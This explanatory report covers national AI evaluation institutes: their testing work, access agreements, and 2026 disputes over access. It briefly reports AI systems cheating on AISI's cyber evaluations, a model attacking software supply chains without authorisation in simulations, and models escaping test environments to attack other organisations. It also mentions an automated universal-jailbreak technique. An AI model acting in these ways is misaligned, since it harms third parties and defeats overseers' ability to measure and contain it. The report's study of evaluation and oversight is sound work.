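# National AI evaluation institutes: what they do, how to measure their output, and how to keep them independent of AI developers

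## What a national AI evaluation institute is and what it does

A national AI evaluation institute is a state body that tests AI models and tells its government what they can do and how safe they are. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments have followed. The institutes mostly test frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at the time. They deal with developers, the companies that train AI models, but few can order a developer to do anything. The institutes produce evidence, and ministers, security agencies and sometimes the public decide what to do with it.

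A case from April 2026 illustrates the work. On 7 April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and published its findings less than two weeks after the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from end to end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.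 Mythos completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI put important limits on these results. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given access, but made no claim about whether it could beat a well-defended one. Mythos also failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control technology. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. These results were soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in mid-May that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in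 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Governments test models that developers already test themselves because a developer's claims about its own model may be right, but may also be advertising. Anthropic, for example, maintained that Mythos was too powerful for general release. AISI had run the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023, as Stephenson Harwood point out, so it could compare Mythos with its predecessors and measure the improvement without having to rule on Anthropic's claim.

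### What sets an institute apart from its neighbours

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that each is a technical government body with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Unlike a regulator, an institute usually cannot demand documents, impose fines or keep a product off the market. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and government ministers, and perhaps publish its findings.

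The distinction between institutes and regulators is less clear in the European Union, where the AI Office does both jobs. It regulates AI across the whole EU market, but it also counts evaluating general-purpose models among its core activities and has a unit for AI safety. Araujo and colleagues treat it as a contemporary of the first institutes but distinct from them, which seems right.

Standards bodies are harder to tell apart from institutes, because the American institute is part of one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes measurement methods and technical guidelines that industry may adopt. A standards body describes how anyone should carry out a test, whereas an institute tests a particular model and reports the result. Araujo and colleagues record the complaint that institutes duplicate existing standards work. The complaint has some force against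 writing guidelines but much less against testing, because the British government could not have learned what Mythos could do from a guideline on measuring cyber skill.

Private evaluators run many of the same tests as national institutes, and AISI works with them. For example, AISI and Irregular, a private security firm, studied how computing budgets affect cyber tests. Unlike an institute, which answers to a government, a private evaluator answers to its clients, funders or owners. Institutes can also share findings with intelligence agencies and speak with the authority of a state. A proposed hybrid, the independent verification organisation, is a private evaluator that a government licenses or designates to do part of this work.

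### What "sovereign" adds

Officials and commentators sometimes call this kind of testing "sovereign", which in practice means that a state can judge a model without relying on the developer's account or another government's. Britain has most of what this requires: technical staff, several years of its own test results, and priority access to state supercomputers. But it does not own the leading models, a gap that became visible in the autumn of 2026.

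*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the White House made this request in late September. The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". About two weeks later, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), so the evidence for both the request and its withdrawal comes from press reports. AISI may not have lost any tests, but the episode showed that Britain's ability to evaluate American models independently before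 release depends on American consent, which Washington can withdraw informally and at short notice.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's output, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test these models. An institute needs no permission to examine them, and no foreign government can withdraw its access. A state can therefore judge such a model entirely independently, but only after its release.

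### The work itself

Most of an institute's activity hangs on testing, and three concepts organise it.

Pre-deployment testing is testing a model before the public can use it. In December 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1. An access agreement normally sets what the institute may examine, when, and what it may publish. The developer publishes its own record of tests and risks in a system card at release. Early testing gives the developer a chance to fix problems before release, but the version tested may not be the version that people end up using. AISI therefore tests after launch as well. The two Mythos results of April and May show why, since a newer version solved a problem in May that the earlier version had not solved in April.

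A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when pushed to do its best. In the April tests, AISI explicitly told Mythos to attack, gave it network access, and let each attempt at a range run to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at that limit. In later work listed among AISI's publications, staff showed that raising such limits changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. A capability score is therefore closer to a lower bound on what a model can do than to an upper bound, and two institutes that set different token limits can honestly report different scores for the same model.

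A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections resist misuse, meaning how hard a malicious user must work to get harmful help from a model that may be capable of giving it. In February 2026 AISI presented Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's protections across many requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. Open-weight models are especially difficult to protect because users can retrain them. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective and selective protection for open-weight protein models, but that it might not survive further training by a user.

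The two kinds of evaluation measure different parts of the risk. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be fairly safe to offer through the company's servers but quite unsafe to publish as open weights. Neither kind fully covers a model that misbehaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, and AISI tests for that too. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

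Institutes spend a growing share of their effort on foreign models, especially in the United States. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* says the American institute's tasks include assessing "adversary" systems for security flaws, hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence. The institute assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. In July, it and AISI carried out a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber skills.

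The American body's task list also includes tracking the state of international competition and securing "U.S. dominance" of international standards, so the officials it answers to have reason to welcome a finding that a Chinese model lags. The Kimi K3 result is more credible because Britain's AISI also signed it, and AISI's published aims include no such goals. AISI's own measurements also suggest that the gap has narrowed. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

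Institutes also have to check that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the right answer in a way the testers did not intend, its score no longer measures the skill being tested. Someone has to read the records of the run to find this out, and without that work the headline scores are of little use.

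Some of the research produces tools. AISI's best-known tool is Inspect, a software framework for testing language models, which it released as open source in April 2024. Inspect provides the functions that nearly every test needs: writing the prompts, letting the model use other software, carrying on a dialogue over several turns, and having another model grade the answers. A small institute can build on Inspect and use its limited staff time for questions specific to its country. In 2026 AISI added optstop, which keeps a test running where the results are still uncertain and stops it where further runs would add little.

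Advice to government is the function with the least public record, because much of it happens in private. AISI's appointments and partnerships give some indication of it. According to the institute's description of its leaders, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The institute also published guidance on how defenders can use advanced AI with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helps organisations defend their networks. The Mythos post ended with similar advice for ordinary organisations to install security updates, control who has access and keep proper logs.

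The American and British institutes contribute to standards in different ways, though developers don't have to follow the guidance of either. The American institute works with the rest of NIST on guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards. Britain's AISI is not part of a standards body and publishes its own views, such as a set of principles for safeguard evaluation in February 2025 and a paper on technical best practice for frontier developers in October 2026.

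Several measures describe an institute's output. Throughput is the number of evaluations completed per unit of time, at a stated depth. Depth is the effort put into one evaluation: the computing budget, the number of runs, the hours of expert time and the range of risks covered. The depth of the Mythos range tests included ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Turnaround time runs from the day the institute receives access to the day it delivers its findings. AISI had access to Mythos before the model was announced, so the time between the announcement and AISI's post is not a turnaround time. Coverage is the share of relevant model releases that the institute tested, whether before or after release. An evaluator-week is one week of work by one technical staff member. These measures trade off against each other; for example, an institute can double its throughput by halving the depth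 of its evaluations.

### From Bletchley to two changes of name

The idea of a national AI evaluation institute is usually credited to Britain. In April 2023 its government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate public work on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The declaration that governments signed there focused on "frontier" AI and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Those two areas still dominate the institutes' test suites. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month. By February 2024 the British institute had begun testing models before deployment, and in April the two countries agreed to test models jointly.

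In February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute. Its later work suggests that it gave more weight to crime and security but kept its older safety agenda, although the new name suggests a narrower focus on criminals, hackers and hostile states. Within months the institute was publishing on the criminal use of AI, and it went on to cover fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It had already tested for cyber, chemical and biological dangers in 2024, under the old name. The research areas it lists in 2026 also include whether models behave as their developers intend, how AI might influence people's views, and how society can withstand the spread of AI.

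The American change of June 2025 was more openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) read the announcement as a continued commitment to standards, with the emphasis moved from safety to secure innovation. Carvao also found it somewhat contradictory for Lutnick to say that the centre would uphold national security standards and that those standards would not limit innovators. The American non-profit SSTI reported that the centre would be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. Its new remit also included voluntary agreements with developers and the development of guidelines.

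In the autumn of 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September in which President Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage. The timing and vocabulary suggest that the order prompted the new name. The institute's remit appears unchanged, since the opening tasks on CAISSI's current list repeat those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

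CAISSI also changed in larger ways without being renamed. It formally remains a unit of the Commerce Department, but in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Critics quoted in the article fear that politics or the technology industry will influence the centre's findings. The general term for this danger is capture, in which a public body comes to serve those it oversees instead of the public.

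### Who has one

The table lists the bodies that do this work or similar work. The British and American entries are current as of 2026. The Australian entry is based on AISI's announcement of an agreement between the two institutes in May 2026. The other entries come from an October 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues. They record how those bodies began, but the field changes quickly, so they may not describe what the bodies do now.

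| Jurisdiction | Body and where it sits | Start | Main task | Tests models itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 | Testing frontier models; research on risks and remedies | Yes |
| United States | CAISSI, in NIST, part of the Commerce Department | 2023 | Testing for national security risks; foreign models; voluntary standards | Yes |
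| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | 2024 | Regulation and codes of practice | Evaluations among its tasks |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | 2024 | Standards and evaluations | Evaluations among its tasks |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, an existing body with a new role | 2022; new role in 2024 | Research | Unclear |
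| Canada | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Evaluations | Intended; no public results by late 2024 |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | By 2024 | Research, innovation and evaluations | Evaluations among its tasks |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | By May 2026 | Includes evaluation practice, shared with AISI | Unclear |
| China | AI Safety Network, a grouping of Chinese organisations | By 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |

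China's entry barely fits the definition. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in the network and could not tell whether its listed projects were its own or work its members would have done anyway. They called the French case distinctive because France gave priority to aims other than safety, especially innovation. They thought it might start a second wave of institutes with a broader purpose. They suggested that this model could appeal to a wider range of countries, especially developing ones, and pointed to India, where the 2024 debate centred on AI in health, education and agriculture.

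India, South Korea and Germany were missing from the 2024 list, but all three have since taken some part in this work. India hosted an international AI summit in 2026, the institutes' international network met in Seoul that July, and Germany signed a joint statement with Britain in June on the safety and security of advanced AI. A country can host a meeting or sign a statement without having its own team that can test a frontier model, so these events don't show whether any of the three has one.

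## Getting access to the models

Anyone can test an open-weight model, but a closed model runs only on its developer's servers, so an institute gets only the access the developer allows. The extent of that access limits what the institute can conclude, and the legal basis for the access determines who can end it.

### What each level of access allows

The table lists the levels of access roughly from shallowest to deepest. Developers can also combine levels, for example by offering an early version of a model with its filters off but withholding the weights.

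| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that any customer can use | How the released product behaves and how easily its protections give way | Everything before release; abilities behind the filters |
| Early interface | A similar connection before launch | What a near-final version can do, while the developer can still change it | Whether the launched version is the same |
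| Safety filters off | A version that rarely or never refuses | What an attacker who defeated the protections would gain | How hard the protections are to defeat |
| Written reasoning | The text a model produces while working out its answer | Whether it solved the task honestly, and whether it wrote about being in a test | Whatever the model does not write down |
| Weights | The trained parameters | What retraining can bring out; what happens inside the model as it answers | Where its behaviour came from |
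| Training information | Data, methods and computing power | Whether test questions leaked into the training data; which behaviour the developer rewarded | How the developer uses and guards the model |
| Internal company data | Incident logs, unpublished tests, security records | Whether the company follows its own rules | Whatever the company leaves out |

Turning off the filters makes a large difference to a capability evaluation. If a model declines to help plan a chemical attack through the public interface, an evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it and refuses. The evaluator can usually find out by testing an unfiltered version, but still needs the released version to measure how well the product resists misuse.

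A model's written reasoning helps evaluators detect the kind of cheating that AISI found in its own cyber tests. A final answer may look the same whether the model broke into the target or found the solution in the test software, but the reasoning often shows which it did. Because a model may not write down everything that influences it, reasoning that looks honest is weaker evidence than reasoning that reveals cheating.

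An institute that has a model's weights can retrain the model and see what someone who stole the weights could do with it. But the weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an institute that held them would attract spies.

Testing a model cannot show evaluators some important facts, such as whether the developer's staff raised concerns about it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a report by the New York Times, which had seen company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. Months later, OpenAI software escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

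The American institute has early access to models. According to NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement doesn't mention weights or training information, or specify whether evaluators see the models' reasoning.

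AISI has also had early access to models, including Mythos, and sometimes deeper access. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given AISI model variants with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the internal model that monitors for misuse. OpenAI chose to do this for one project, and AISI gained no right to the same access for the next model.

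### Access by agreement

Britain's AISI relies entirely on the goodwill of developers for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and that only legislation could give it one.

CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI rest on the same basis. They cover joint research and testing before and after release. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part through a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that their agreements continue under updated memoranda. CAISI therefore has agreements with five developers, but not with Meta. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more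 than 40 evaluations by May, including some of models that were still unreleased, but did not break the figure down by depth.

CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A voluntary agreement can therefore change when a government's priorities do, even if the developer would have kept the old terms. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, identifies two other weaknesses in the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out other frontier companies.

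### Pressure short of law

The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reported that an earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. After weeks of conflict inside the White House, President Trump signed a voluntary version on 2 June 2026.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners, which could include operators of critical infrastructure, would get the model before the public does. Government access could therefore start well over 30 days before the public launch, whereas news reports usually describe the order as a request for models 30 days before public release.

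The order applies only to "covered frontier models", a category based on a model's skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified threshold. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

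In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, and leaving the final decision to the government. This would take some extra time, but it would fix the problem without making the threshold public.

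Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form". But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

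The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) records. According to Techopedia, Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained filter, after CAISI had checked that the filter blocked the technique at issue in more than 99% of attempts. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, since researchers could reproduce the same behaviour on other companies' models. CAISI's test had become part of the process for returning the model to the market, although CAISI had no formal power over that market.

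Something similar but milder happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same weeks. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked the company to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios called it the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. About 20 companies received the preview on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a general release.

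OpenAI presented the limits as a short-term step taken at the government's request, and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". No law required the company to agree, but the request was hard to refuse because a letter from the Commerce Department had just cost a competitor access to its own products.

The permanent arrangement remains mostly secret. White House staff walked companies through the finished framework on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government did not plan to release it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the companies could not scan or photograph the document and were largely working from memory. People familiar with it still could not tell who would review the models or how to define a covered model. One summarised the definition as "you know when you're making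 a new" frontier model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished on 10 September.

It emerged in August that the review covers only closed models, according to an AFP report in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The exemption for open models is probably meant to help American ones compete with Chinese ones. It is awkward for safety, because a developer can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall published weights.

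At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force went further, saying that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. That would give the government information about failures, but not access to models before they fail.

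### Legal power in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had statutory power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives, but only if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. For these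 evaluations, the Commission can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

On paper, the EU AI Act gives the Commission deeper access to models than AISI or CAISI can insist on, but its powers are weakest before release. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on models not yet placed on the market or put into service. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, so officials may know that a model is coming, but they have no clear right to test it at that stage. A model that a company uses only internally, or offers only to American customers, may fall outside their powers altogether.

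OpenAI and Anthropic are about to test the research exemption. In July, both disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argued that the law does not cover such testing because of the exemption, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations as soon as that month. If the Commission loses the argument over the exemption, it will mostly use its inspection power on models that Europeans are already using.

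### The 17 days when Britain lost access

Britain's reliance on goodwill caused trouble in September 2026. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Stan reported that Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identified these as the launches at issue and counted them as AISI's second setback of the month.

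The reason became public on 24 September, when the news site Politico reported the White House's request and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

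The request matched the June order, which put the American government first and "other trusted partners" after it. In August, Axios had found it unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, and the British government had not answered Axios's questions. By late September, AISI was evidently waiting behind the American agencies, whether or not it formally counted as a partner.

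On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The gap in access may have been longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico story. There is no public explanation for the reversal. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain.

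Formally, the companies could decide whether to share the models with AISI, since no published American order forbade it and no British law required it. In practice the White House decided, because it could ask them not to share the models and they had seen in June what might follow a refusal. AISI could not insist on access or appeal. Its good access in April came from agreements with the developers, which didn't bind the White House, the only party that objected.

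### Whether Britain will legislate

In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. But Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His 30 November statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on subjects including disclosure of risks and independent checks.

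The AI Security Institute took the same position in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's story, writing that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Meanwhile, developers have continued to make pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on 4 December that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

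So Britain looks unlikely to gain a power to compel access soon. Such a power would also have had limited effect in September. A British law could penalise a company for selling a model in Britain without letting AISI test it, but it could not stop the United States from forbidding the company to hand the model over. A developer facing both demands would probably obey the US government and delay its British launch. But with such a law in place, the White House would have had to issue a formal order conflicting with an ally's law. Without one, an informal request was enough.

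### Agreement or compulsion

The best argument for voluntary access is speed. AISI was testing models before deployment within about three months of its launch. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission had to wait two more years for its enforcement powers. Agreements are also quick to change. CAISI drafted its agreements so that they could keep up with new capabilities, whereas a statute that lists today's dangerous capabilities may be out of date within a year.

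The effect of legal compulsion on candour is harder to assess. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it can't easily make engineers mention the odd behaviour they noticed last week. Companies that expect a fine may let their lawyers answer the institute's questions. AISI and CAISI have both received unfiltered models by agreement, which suggests that trust leads to deeper access. But OpenAI's experts cooperated closely under heavy pressure, staying in Washington to answer CAISI's questions while the company waited for permission to release GPT-5.6. Compulsion may therefore harm cooperation less than its critics fear.

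Voluntary access leaves gaps even when institutes and developers have good relations. The Congressional Research Service warns that the American framework could miss models if major developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The developers that decline may well be those with the most to hide. Voluntary access also gives an institute a reason to soften its report on one model, because it needs the developer's permission to test the next.

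Companies have their own reasons to want a law. Microsoft, which already has an agreement with CAISI, argues in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, that government testing of the most advanced models before release should be mandatory. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, complained in August that the United States still lacked a "statutory, predictable process". He thought that a voluntary review covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of firms. Under a statute, a company can read the threshold and challenge a decision in court. The Next Web described the American combination of secret benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview as a "de facto gating mechanism" that lets companies do neither. Support among governments is growing too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes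 frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing in September.

The power to test a model is separate from the power to approve its release. The usual objection to compulsory access is delay, and OpenAI's complaint that the process for GPT-5.6 "keeps the best tools from users" is a fair one about government approval. But a law could give an institute the right to test a model for three weeks before launch without giving anyone the right to stop the launch. In June and July, the US government did nearly the reverse, holding up releases without any published rule on what its testers could see.

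A narrow legal right supplemented by voluntary agreements seems better than either alone. The law would guarantee an institute notice of new frontier models, early access to them and an unfiltered version. Weights, training information and long research projects depend most on trust, so the law could leave those to voluntary agreements. This works only for a government with enough leverage over developers. The United States has it because the leading companies are there, and the European Union has it because of its market. If a small country passed such a law alone, developers might release new models there later.

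### After a refusal

If a developer refuses an institute early access, the institute can still test the product after launch as an ordinary customer. But it loses the chance to prompt changes before release and must test with the public filters in place. The developer's terms of use may also forbid some of the attacks that a safeguard evaluation needs, so the institute should settle this in advance. The delay matters less when a model is on sale for months and changes during that time. If a developer restricts a model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the institute cannot test it this way either.

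Open-weight models are the most dependable ones for an institute to work on, since it can run them without filters, retrain them and read their reasoning in full. AISI found that open models lag closed ones only slightly on cyber tasks, so tests of the best open models also give a rough idea of what closed models could do about half a year earlier. These tests cannot show what new capabilities the newest closed model has.

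Publishing the refusal takes almost no effort. An institute could keep a public list of major releases and record whether it had access to each, from what date and at what level, provided that its agreements allow this. Readers of a system card could then see at once that no state body had tested the model. De Zoete's acknowledgement did something similar for a single model. The reversal came 17 days after the story became public. Publicity may have helped, although British diplomats were presumably also working on it. A list works best if the institute starts it while relations are good, because an entry then looks like routine record-keeping instead of a protest.

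Procurement gives a government some leverage over developers without a new power to compel access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for testing AI in critical national infrastructure, where the state may want domestic firms to do the evaluating. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that meet those requirements. A government could go further and refuse to buy any frontier model that its institute has not examined, which would give developers that want public contracts a commercial reason to grant access. The strength of this threat depends on the size of the contracts, and it fails if ministries want a model badly enough to ask for an exception.

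## Running an evaluation, from first access to final report

An institute has to do most of the work on an evaluation before it receives the model, because evaluators who start writing tasks when access begins will probably finish after the launch. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. It then had four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026, to test a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

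### Choosing the question and preparing the tasks

Evaluators need a question that is specific enough to test and whose answer could change someone's decision. For example, they could ask whether the model can break into a well-defended company network when it has only a general goal and no human help. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague. OpenAI uses a criterion similar to the network question for "Critical", the top tier of its cyber risk scale, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so the answer bears on how strictly the company has to guard the model. The evaluators should also write down in advance what result would count as a yes, because an awkward score is easy to explain away afterwards.

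The institute next chooses which risk areas to test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, lists the six that AISI works on: cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, loss of human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. A new institute with a dozen staff cannot cover all six well. It would do better to pick one or two where its government could act on a bad result, for instance by warning hospitals or tightening controls on laboratory supplies.

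The cheapest tasks are question sets and capture-the-flag challenges that software can mark. In a long-form task, the model writes something like step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment, and an expert or another model grades them. In an agent task, the model acts in a simulated environment, such as a cyber range. In an uplift study, volunteers attempt a task with or without a model's help. Both cost and resemblance to real misuse rise roughly in that order. AISI began its cyber work by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges. It then began building its own ranges because the public challenges were too simple and rarely included defensive monitoring, as Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025).

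A score means little unless the evaluators know how well people do on the same task. AISI rates each of its narrower cyber tasks by the time an expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them, so its baselines are weakest at the level where the newest models work.

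Hard tasks are scarce too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down the 70 tasks AISI uses for comparisons over time: 18 require only a general technical background, 25 are at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. Reliably solving one more expert task raises a model's score at that level by over 12 percentage points.

### Running the model and reading the record

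Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. The evaluators ask the developer to switch off the filters. They also write clear instructions, provide tools, and build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use those tools and split a job into parts. According to AISI, the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold. The computing budget also affects results.

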